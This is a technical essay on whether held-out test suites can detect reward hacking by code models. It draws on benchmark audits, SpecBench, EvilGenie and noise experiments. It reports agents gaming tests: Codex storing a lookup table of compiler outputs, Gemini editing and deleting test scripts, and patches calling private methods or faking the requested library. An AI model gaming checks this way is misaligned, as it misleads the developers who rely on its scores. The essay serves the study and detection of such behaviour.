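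The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the rest. Looking at failures also tends to reveal tests that are too strict and miss tests that are too lenient. The audit found these flaws even though three experts had checked every problem in an earlier review.

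OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task counted 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark. This time the tests clearly erred in both directions. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common choice of main issue was low test coverage, which lets incomplete solutions pass, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

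The best pass rate that OpenAI gives for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers judged all but 482 tasks broken, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they judged broken. Some of these solutions may be right, but passing a broken task is weak evidence that they are.

OpenAI says the tests are strict because developers write them to check one specific change, not to define what every valid solution must do. The tests often work well for checking that change.

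### How these errors distort the gap

Suppose the held-out suite accepts a share $a$ of the correct programs and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. If $c$ is the share of programs that are correct, the measured gold score is

$$m = ca + (1 - c)\,b$$

Subtracting this from the pass rate $p$ on the reward suite gives

$$p - m = (p - c) + c(1 - a) - (1 - c)\,b$$

The first part, $p - c$, is the true gap. Held-out tests increase the measured gap when they reject correct programs and reduce it when they accept wrong ones. The table applies this to the earlier lenient reward suite, where half the programs are correct and 64% pass.

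| Held-out suite | $a$ | $b$ | Measured gold score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| Too lenient | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| Too strict | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | +0.24 |
| Both faults | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | +0.14 |

The last suite gives the right answer only because its errors cancel. A strict suite can also create a false alarm. Suppose the reward suite is perfect and the held-out suite accepts 70% of correct programs and no wrong ones. If the share of correct programs rises from 50% to 80%, the measured gap grows from 15 to 24 points, even though the policy has improved.

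If developers know $a$ and $b$, they can recover the true share as $c = (m - b)/(a - b)$. They can estimate both by running the suite on programs they already know to be right or wrong. As long as $a$ and $b$ stay fixed and $a$ is larger, $m$ changes in the same direction as $c$, but by only $(a - b)$ times as much, so a noisy suite would still show whether the policy is getting better or worse.

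But $b$ may not stay fixed, because training changes which wrong programs the policy writes. If both suites miss the same mistakes, the policy moves towards programs that the held-out suite can't catch.

The conference presentation *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an AtCoder problem where this could happen. A player starts on any square in a row and keeps moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The program has to find the largest possible number of moves. A fast program goes along the row once, counting the moves in the current run. A slow program tries every starting square and walks right from each. Both finish quickly on short rows and on random heights, but on 100,000 steadily falling heights the slow program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time.

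Suppose neither suite contains such a row. A model wrote the inputs in the reward suite directly and kept them short, while the human-written suite lost its long inputs when someone collected it from the web. The made-up numbers below are for 100 programs at each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Correct | Too slow | Wrong answer | Pass reward suite | Pass held-out suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
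| After training | 50 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

The slow program is easier to write without mistakes, so the policy earns more reward by switching to it. Both scores rise by 20 points and the gap stays at zero, while the number of correct programs falls from 60 to 50. This overoptimization is not visible in either score. In the formula, $b$ has risen from 10/40 to 40/50. If the held-out suite had included a single long, falling row, the gap would have been 10 points before training and 40 after.

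The scenario is plausible. In He and colleagues' data, 30.0% of the incorrect programs from three language models failed because they exceeded the time limit, about twice the share among incorrect human programs. For the weakest of the three models, only 42% of the programs that passed a suite of directly written inputs were correct, compared with 79% of those that passed the complete set of generated tests.

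Overlapping errors also inflate the measured precision. In the lenient case, 15 of the 64 programs that pass the reward suite are wrong, so precision is 77%. Suppose the held-out suite accepts every correct program and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. If its errors are unrelated to those of the reward suite, it accepts about 3 of the 15, and the measured precision is 81%. If all 10 wrong programs it accepts are among the 15, the measured precision is 92%. The measured gap is 4 points in both cases.

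### When human authorship helps

Human-written tests are useful mainly if they miss different faults from the generated ones. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests a model writes after faulty code often repeat the code's faults, and catch significantly fewer of them than tests written independently. A person who writes tests from the problem statement, without seeing the model's program, at least avoids picking up faults from it.

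*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) goes further, arguing that suites built from model-generated data mirror the models' own errors. Its evidence is that such suites often miss bugs in human-written programs. This is a weaker objection to using them to measure a policy, because the programs under test also come from a model. It is more important that the suite catches the policy's mistakes after training has favoured those that the reward suite misses.

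Evidence also suggests that people and models overlook similar things when they write tests. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests from four language models and found that they concentrated on normal inputs and expected behaviour, leaving unusual values and error cases unchecked. Shi and Luo note that human-written tests have the same bias. Both kinds of test may therefore miss a case such as an empty list.

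Human experts can still be better than models at deliberately looking for faults. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) reported that human experts did substantially better than the best models it evaluated. Those models included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, so the result may well be out of date.

More recent systems generate tests that agree closely with official judges. *AutoCode* (2025) compared its verdicts with those of Codeforces on 720 recent problems, using 33 model-written programs for each. It wrongly accepted 1.3% of the incorrect programs and wrongly rejected 1.2% of the correct ones, which corresponds to $b = 0.013$ and $a = 0.988$. This can't show that generated tests are better than the official ones, because the official verdicts were the standard. But a suite this accurate probably measures correctness better than a handful of truncated tests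 from the web. However, the models that wrote the programs had not trained against the suite, and $b$ could rise if one did.

Part of the advantage comes from the number of tests. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the researchers ran more tests per problem. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a wrong program that passed a benchmark's entire test suite but failed on a model-generated input. Ye and colleagues found that their best generated suite caught 95.6% of a set of wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for the original tests in TACO, another dataset of contest problems. They say human experts wrote the original tests, but He and colleagues say TACO relies on model-written inputs, so this isn't a clean comparison of human-written and model-written tests.

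Generated tests can also be less strict than human-written ones. In AuraForge, Wang and colleagues generated security tests that check whether an attack succeeds, regardless of how the program prevents it. For example, a program may stop an unauthorized user by redirecting them or by refusing the request, and both should pass. On tasks that had human-written security tests, the generated tests wrongly rejected secure programs 83% less often than the human-written ones did.

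These good results depend on checking the tests against something reliable. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that unchecked model-written suites accepted only 4–44% of correct programs, while suites first checked against known-correct programs accepted at least 95%. He and colleagues similarly took the expected answers from the agreed outputs of up to eight human-written solutions. People then contribute solutions rather than tests, which may be a better use of their time.

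Developers without a good human-written suite can therefore withhold a generated one, as long as its expected outputs come from trusted solutions and its inputs come from a different method than the reward suite's. Developers who have both kinds of suite should report the two held-out scores separately. When a program passes one suite and fails the other, a person should read the program before deciding which suite is wrong.

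## What a failed held-out test shows about the model

If the held-out suite is correct, a program that fails it is faulty, and the generated tests it passed missed the fault. People also write programs that pass one suite and fail another, and so does software far simpler than a language model. The failure alone therefore doesn't show that the model gamed the generated tests, though some researchers conclude that it did.

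### Program repair

A repair tool tries many small edits to a faulty program until the edited program (the patch) passes every test in a suite. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) checked whether such patches were correct or merely fitted the tests. It used 998 faulty programs from an introductory C course, written for six small assignments such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's description. KLEE, a tool that analyses a program to find inputs that exercise its branches, generated most of the other from the instructor's solution.

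The researchers gave two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, the 778 programs that passed some but not all of the instructor's tests. Each tool made 62,240 attempts, using between a quarter and all of those tests. GenProg found a patch in 25.9% of its attempts and TrpAutoRepair in 31.1%. The median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the KLEE tests. Patches did better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, the repair was more likely to break something else than to improve the program.

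The researchers also swapped the roles of the two suites, and patches based on the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests. This is the closer parallel to training on generated tests and holding out human-written ones, though not an exact one. KLEE is not a language model, and the expected outputs came from a correct solution, so the tests were incomplete but not wrong.

One GenProg patch for the median assignment made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one KLEE test met that condition, with the input 2, 0, 1, whose median is the third number. The patched program passed all six KLEE tests but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than before the repair. The patch cannot have been deliberate cheating, because GenProg has no access to the assignment's description and just recombines random edits until the tests pass.

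The students' own fixes also often failed the KLEE tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools'. The students never saw the instructor's tests, and after each submission they learned only how many tests they had passed. They therefore couldn't have copied the answers, and most of their failures were presumably ordinary mistakes. A policy in training is often in a similar position, since it may get only a score, but it gets far more attempts.

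*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with language models on 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, a model wrote a patch and a separate system wrote a test from the issue's description. The project's human-written tests stayed hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed.

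The models had not revised any of these patches in response to the generated tests, so tailoring to those tests can't explain the failures. Either the generated tests missed real faults or the hidden tests rejected valid patches. OpenAI's audit found that the second problem is common in this benchmark.

The researchers then let the models revise the patches that had failed their generated tests. After revision, another 22 of Claude's patches passed the generated tests, but 14 or 15 of those failed the hidden tests (the paper gives both numbers). The overall failure rate rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o.

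About two in three of the revised patches failed the hidden tests, but this may not be evidence of gaming, because Claude's first patch had already failed on these issues and they were probably harder. When the researchers hid the generated test from Claude during revision, 13 of the 18 patches that passed it still failed the hidden tests. When they also withheld other debugging information, 8 of 14 failed. With so few patches, there is no clear sign that seeing the test made the problem worse.

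Some patches were nevertheless tailored to the test, as their code showed. One called a text-replacement function three times just to pass the generated test. Others used reflection, which lets code inspect and access other code, to call methods the project had marked private.

### The missing premise

*SpecBench* makes the inference from a failed test to gaming explicit by defining the "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on tests the agent can see minus the pass rate on held-out tests. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, with one of about 110,000. Each task has on average 59 visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, and 93 held-out tests, which are used to score the result. The visible tests serve as the reward suite, although the agents search for a good program and no training takes place.

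The 90th percentile of the gap across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The abstract gives 28 points without specifying the percentile. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.21, so solution size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

*SpecBench* doesn't state who wrote most of its tests. The exception is the C compiler task, where 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the GCC torture suite, an established collection of C programs for checking compilers. The gap therefore may not measure the difference between generated and human-written tests.

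The researchers argue that a positive gap shows that the agent gamed the visible tests. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The program passes the visible tests.
2. It fails a held-out test.
3. The held-out test requires nothing that the specification doesn't.
4. Therefore, the model gamed the visible tests.

The premises show that the program doesn't meet the specification and that the visible tests failed to reveal this. The conclusion also requires the assumption that an honest attempt by the same model would have passed. *SpecBench*'s reference programs pass both suites, which supports the third premise by showing that the tests don't contradict one another, but doesn't show that the model could have written such a program.

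Defining gaming as any excess of the visible score over the held-out score would avoid the extra assumption. The conclusion would then follow immediately, but it would no longer describe what the model did. Developers would still need to know that, because stored answers call for a change to the scoring, while an error in a real attempt at the problem may only call for a better test or a more capable model.

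### Four programs that fail

Suppose the task is to decide whether a positive whole number is prime. The visible tests use 2, 7, 9, 15 and 17, and the held-out tests use 1, 23, 49 and 1,000,000,007. Here are four programs that pass every visible test:

- The lookup table stores the five visible answers and returns "not prime" for any other number.
- The heuristic handles 1 correctly, but for larger numbers it checks only whether 2, 3 or 5 is a smaller divisor.
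- The incomplete program tries every possible divisor up to the square root but returns "prime" for 1.
- The slow program is always right, but it tries every smaller number as a divisor.

| Program | 1 | 23 | 49 | 1,000,000,007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Heuristic | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Incomplete | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Slow | Pass | Pass | Pass | Out of time |

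All four programs pass the visible suite and fail the held-out one, so an all-or-nothing score can't distinguish them. Counting failures sets apart only the lookup table, which fails two tests. The heuristic fails as many tests as each of the two honest attempts.

The lookup table is the clearest case of gaming. Almost any code model could write a proper test for prime numbers, so failing the held-out tests is good evidence that the model gamed the visible ones. Failure is weaker evidence on a hard task, where an honest attempt might fail too. On *SpecBench*'s C compiler task, the coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, which its own "compiler" used to look up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. But an earlier program in the same run, a real compiler of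 7,900 lines, passed only 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests, so an honest attempt would very likely have failed too. We know that Codex gamed the tests because of the table in the code. The software managing the search also contributed, because it chose the table over the real compiler for its higher visible score.

The **heuristic** is harder to classify. A model may write one because it can't find a full solution, or because a partial one is enough to pass. The program can be identical in both cases, so reading the code may not show which reason applies.

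The **incomplete program** is an honest attempt that failed, so the extra premise is false. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a less trivial example, in which a program that validates web addresses passes all the visible tests but mishandles deeply nested subdomains and encoded delimiters. In that study, 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones, depending on the method. In one set of 55 cases, the model made no revisions because its programs had already passed the visible tests, but five of the programs failed the hidden tests.

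The **slow program** is also an honest attempt. If the specification sets a time limit, the program exceeds it. If it doesn't, the held-out test requires more than the specification does, and the third premise is false as well.

*Countdown-Code* accordingly warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking.

### Gaps without gaming

The held-out tests in *SpecBench* are harder by design because they combine features. Suppose an agent makes every feature of a database work alone, and any two features work together with probability 0.8. A query with three features involves three pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the query succeeds with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. The agent would score 100% on the visible tests and about 51% on the held-out tests, a gap of 49 points without any gaming. Larger programs have more pairs that can go wrong,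 so the gap would also grow with code size.

Agents often failed *SpecBench*'s database task by writing features that did not work together. One program handled joins, grouping and filters with separate pieces of code that shared no information about the tables. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. *SpecBench* reports that this was not deliberate reward hacking, and that deliberate exploits were rare overall and much less common than failures to combine features.

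The researchers take the weaker models' larger gaps as a sign that these models hack more. A simpler explanation is that weaker models are worse at the harder tests. The researchers tried to close the gap by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite, and the results also point to limited ability on at least some tasks. The gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent had apparently been able to do that work but had no signal to do it. On the C compiler task, however, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The researchers suggest that some of the combinations were difficult to implement.

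An even clearer case is Claude's C Compiler, 186,000 lines of code that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It was developed against the GCC torture suite and never tuned on *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and gaming the visible tests can't explain that 14.5-point gap. Nearly all the failures were on invalid C programs that a compiler should reject, such as one with a `break` outside any loop. The torture suite didn't test whether the compiler rejected such programs.

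The researchers still count this as reward hacking, on the grounds that the compiler had fitted the torture suite and missed part of the language. The result certainly shows that the torture suite did not catch some of the compiler's faults. The real gap may be even larger than the measured one, because the torture suite also supplied half the held-out tests. If the compiler passed all 150 of those, it passed only about 66% of the rest.

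Unintended gaps also occur in reinforcement learning. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate scoring flaw. Each flaw had its own exploitable checker, and a secure checker scored the same programs. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models on the exploitable reward and tracked the gap between the two scores.

The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Although the setting was built to elicit hacking, part of the gap came from ordinary bugs. Many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs that passed because the exploitable checker had too few tests. Inadequate test coverage was one of the 26 planted flaws, and the smallest model often "exploited" it because its honest programs failed on edge cases. EleutherAI reports fewer of these spurious hacks in later versions of the dataset.

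### What reviewers found in EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* compares held-out tests with a human reading of the code. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and withholds a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents can read and edit the remaining tests and the script that runs them, and nobody tells them that more tests exist. Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted every problem. Human reviewers then examined the programs that an automated method had flagged.

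The table adds up the results on the 145 problems without known faults in their tests, with *EvilGenie*'s percentages converted to numbers of programs.

| Reviewed category | Passed all tests | Failed only held-out tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic or other misbehaviour | 8 | 3 | 25 |

Of the nine programs that failed only the held-out tests, two were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were legitimate attempts. Each legitimate attempt failed a single held-out test because the program was too slow or missed an edge case. A single failure therefore weakly suggests a legitimate attempt, but agents often combined a real algorithm with stored answers and could pass most of the held-out tests that way.

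The main reason for these numbers is that hacks were rare. Leaving out the heuristics, 3 hacks and 262 legitimate programs passed the visible tests. Two of the three hacks failed a held-out test, compared with 4 of the 262 legitimate programs. The odds that a program was a hack, given that it failed, are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of these failure rates:

$$\frac{3}{262} \times \frac{2/3}{4/262} = \frac{2}{4}$$

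A held-out failure raised the odds of a hack by a factor of about 44, but an honest mistake was still twice as likely as a hack. The counts are far too small to rely on the exact factor, but most held-out failures will still be honest mistakes wherever honest programs greatly outnumber hacks. If a policy has learned to hack on most problems, a held-out failure would usually indicate a hack.

*EvilGenie*'s nine other problems had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Five programs failed only the held-out tests on these problems, and all five were hacks. The inference's conclusion was therefore right for these programs, even though its third premise was false. When tests reject valid answers, storing the expected ones may be the only way to pass, and the models did this much more often on these nine problems than on the others.

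Passing the held-out tests didn't rule out misbehaviour either. The three heuristics passed everything, and Gemini once edited the test script even though its program was correct. In five cases it deleted the script after passing.

### Held-out tests and model judges

*EvilGenie* also had language models classify each program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt, using only the problem statement and the final code. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one of the programs from Codex and Claude Code and missed no known hacks. Flagging every program that passed the visible tests but failed held-out ones would have caught two of those agents' four hacks and wrongly flagged three legitimate programs. The other two hacks failed the visible tests. The researchers concluded that held-out tests added little to a good judge, and stopped using them to detect hacks when they tested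 more models.

This comparison probably favours the judges somewhat. The reviewers read only 27 programs closely, nearly all of them because a judge or another automated method had flagged them, so a hack that every method missed would appear in the table as a legitimate attempt. Contest programs are also short enough for a judge to read in full. The whole comparison rests on 12 confirmed cases.

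Judges seem to do worse on longer work. *EvilGenie* cites an evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The judge in that evaluation missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs. At those error rates, a judge would catch about 15 of the 18 but also flag about 35 honest runs, so most of the runs it flagged would be honest.

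A judge looks for signs of cheating and may accept a clean program with a subtle bug, which held-out tests would find but not explain. The tests are also cheaper to run, and persuasive text in the program doesn't affect their results. *EvilGenie* suggests running the tests first and sending only some programs to a judge, which makes sense in a large training run. But developers who send only the programs that fail held-out tests will miss heuristic solutions that pass them, and those who ignore programs that fail the visible tests will miss unsuccessful hacks.

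### What the gap measures over a run

Over a whole run, the gap measures how much higher the policy's pass rate is on the visible tests than on the held-out ones. This is useful whether the policy is cheating or just making mistakes that the visible tests miss, because in both cases training is rewarding programs that don't work.

Some gap is normal in honest runs. In *hacktrace*, the eight training runs labelled honest ended with gaps between 0.08 and 0.25, while the nine labelled as hacking ended between 0.33 and 0.98. A cutoff of 0.3 would separate these two groups, but it would be a mistake to use it elsewhere, because the *SpecBench* database program would be well above it without any deliberate exploit.

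*BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. Most runs scored at least slightly worse on held-out data, and the runs that a judge labelled as hacks had a much larger median gap. The judge had seen the held-out scores, though, so the larger gap doesn't independently confirm the labels.

A gap can also grow as optimization continues. In an earlier study in *SpecBench*'s appendix, agents worked on speeding up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. After 10 steps, 26.4% of tasks had a faster kernel that brought no improvement when used to train a full model. After 100 steps, the share was 57.8%. *SpecBench* calls all of these cases reward hacking, though some may have been honest improvements that made no difference in the larger system.

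To find out why a gap is growing, developers have to read programs and look for stored answers, attempts to read or change the tests, and special cases that only make sense for particular test inputs. A random sample of 50 programs that pass the reward suite and fail the held-out suite is enough for a rough estimate of the share that are hacks, with a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. Comparing a sample from the start of training with one taken after the gap has widened would show whether the policy is hacking more or just making more mistakes that the reward suite doesn't catch.

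They should also read some programs that pass both suites. *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* describes agents that could get results from a hidden test suite but couldn't read its code. Their scores became almost perfect, but the agents had built the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, and the library the user had asked for was unused or missing.

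## Which errors in a test suite mislead training

Two reward suites can make the same share of mistakes and still produce very different runs. Suppose that three suites each give the wrong verdict on 10% of the programs at the start of training:

- One makes random errors. Every verdict has a 10% chance of coming out reversed, with a new draw each time the suite runs.
- Another makes persistent errors that the policy can't trigger. Its verdicts are right on nine problems in ten and reversed on the tenth, every time.
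- The last makes exploitable errors. It passes any program that exits before the tests run. A tenth of the programs happen to do this at first, but the policy can learn to do it in all of them.

Consider a test suite that gives the wrong result 10% of the time. Random errors largely cancel out, because if the policy trains on a problem ten times, about nine of the updates push it the right way and one pushes it back. Persistent errors affect the same problems every time, so the policy keeps learning the wrong thing on those problems, though they remain a tenth of the total. Exploitable errors start at 10% and become more common as the policy learns to trigger them.

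This section classifies test-suite errors using the scheme in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring in reinforcement learning. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format. A systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it.

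### The threshold for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow training down or can reverse it. In their analysis, the answer depends on a single number,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

where the true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct programs that pass. A perfect suite has $J = 1$, and a suite that ignores the program has $J = 0$. The earlier lenient suite, with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.02, has $J = 0.68$.

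Let $w$ be the share of the policy's programs for a problem that are wrong. Under GRPO, the average update changes it at the rate

$$\dot{w} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong programs become rarer when $J$ is above zero and more common when it is below. This happens because the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by exactly $J/\sigma$.

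If half the programs for a problem are correct, and a suite passes 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones, then $J = 0.6$. Overall, 60% of the programs pass, and $\sigma \approx 0.49$. A passing program gets an advantage of 0.816 and a failing one gets −1.225. The average advantage is $0.9 \times 0.816 - 0.1 \times 1.225 \approx +0.61$ for a correct program and −0.61 for a wrong one, so training improves the policy.

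$J$ can fall below zero. If each generated test has a 90% chance of being right, a correct program passes all ten only about 35% of the time. Suppose that 55% of wrong programs pass, because the sound tests are easy and the faulty ones reflect the policy's misreading of the problem. Then $J = -0.2$. A correct program gets −0.20 on average and a wrong one +0.20, so updates tend to make the policy worse.

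Developers can check the sign of $J$ with a held-out suite. $J$ is positive exactly when the share of correct programs is higher among those that earn the reward than among all programs. In the first example, 75% of the rewarded programs are correct, compared with 50% of all programs. In the second example, 39% of the rewarded programs are correct.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on the full tests, then randomly reversed the verdict with chosen probabilities. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems without reversing any verdicts. Before training, the model's accuracy was 12.8%.

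| $J$ | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The two runs with $J = 0.3$ suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues relate this to their result on how fast errors disappear late in training, but that result predicts the opposite order. The equation above explains the difference better. When most programs are wrong, false positives add a lot of variance to the reward. If we treat the starting accuracy of 12.8% as that of a single problem, $\sigma$ is 0.44 with the false positives and 0.19 with the false negatives, so the useful part of the update is less than half as large with the false positives.

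According to the theory, any suite with $J$ above zero eventually brings the policy to the same accuracy as a perfect one, just more slowly. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they confirm the direction of learning but not the shared endpoint. The prediction also depends on several assumptions:

- Every wrong program for a problem has the same chance of passing.
- The errors are independent of one another.
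- The policy writes a correct program at least occasionally.
- No penalty holds the policy near its starting point. With a KL penalty, accuracy settles at an intermediate level that depends on $J$, so noise lowers the endpoint too.

Even for random errors, the effect on training depends on more than $J$. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics problems in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points with 40% reversed.

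### How the policy can change J

The assumption most likely to fail is that all wrong programs have the same chance of passing. As training shifts the policy towards wrong programs that pass, the FPR rises and $J$ falls, even though the tests haven't changed.

Suppose half the programs for a problem are correct and the suite passes 90% of these. Another 5% of the programs are wrong but take a shortcut that always passes, and the remaining 45% contain ordinary mistakes and always fail. The FPR is 5/50, or 0.1, so $J = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. In the simplest model of selection, the share of each type of program after time $t$ is proportional to its initial share times $e^{ft}$, where $f$ is its pass rate. The table applies this model, with time in arbitrary units.

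| Time | Correct | Shortcut | Other wrong | Pass rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 84% | 11% | 5% | 87% | 0.21 |
| 20 | 58% | 42% | 0% | 94% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 97% | −0.10 |

At first the policy improves, because ordinary mistakes disappear much faster than the shortcut spreads. Once those mistakes are gone, nearly all the remaining wrong programs pass, and $J$ drops below zero. The pass rate then keeps rising while the policy gets worse. A developer who measured $J$ only before training would expect the policy to keep improving.

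Training favors the shortcut here because the shortcut passes more reliably than a correct program. If the suite had accepted every correct program, both would always have passed, and correct programs would have continued to outnumber shortcuts ten to one. Removing false negatives can therefore make false positives less harmful.

Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. When a flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The loss of accuracy depended on how much the trigger increased an answer's reward and how often the policy produced that trigger before training.

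### Noise added to code tests

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random noise in test results a code model can tolerate during training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each, and reversed test results with a chosen probability. They then evaluated the model on 90 other problems, using unaltered tests.

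In the main experiment, a single random draw decided whether to reverse every test result for all 16 programs in a group. Without noise, the policy scored 0.890 on average across two evaluations late in each run, where 1 means passing every test. The average stayed within 0.01 of this with up to 20% noise and was 0.02 lower at 30%. The best score during a run fell by 0.08 at 40% noise and by 0.30 at 50%.

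At 20% noise, the loss could still be more than a point, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval covers only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems.

This type of noise is also unusually gentle. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it, so with a noise rate of $p$ the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

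which points in the right direction whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Reversing the results of individual programs can instead change which programs in a group look better than others. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues did this, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise. There were only two runs with program-level noise, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

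The researchers state that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots, such as a suite that never tests an empty list. They came closer to such errors when they replaced test execution with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's clean score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final clean score was 0.869. They did one run per judge and measured the reward and the clean score on different problems, so the decline is consistent with overoptimization but doesn't prove it.

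### False positives in an existing suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of persistent blind spots in tests that developers already use. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and how to judge it, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with two different rewards. The leaky arm used MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, while the hardened arm used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem from MBPP+, an extension of MBPP.

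Zhang trained both arms on the same 250 problems, rather than randomly assigning problems to each, and used the same five random seeds and 400 steps, so only the reward suite differed. Zhang held out another 128 MBPP problems and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar collection, and scored both arms on them with the generated tests. This reverses the usual roles of human-written and generated tests in this kind of check, and slightly favours the hardened arm, which had trained on tests of the same kind.

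| Measurement | Result | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score, hardened minus leaky | 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74) | Yes |
| False positives among rewarded programs, leaky problems and clean problems | 45.9% and 2.1% | Yes |
| Correlation between an audit before training and false positives during it | 0.80 | Yes |
| False positives that contained a real fault | 47.6% (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) | No |
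| Held-out score on leaky problems only, hardened minus leaky | 1.60 points (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82) | No |

The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but its held-out score was almost the same. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75. That margin is fairly generous, because training added only about 2 points to the held-out score. The result rules out a large loss, but a loss of 0.75 points would still be meaningful, since it is about a third of the gain from training.

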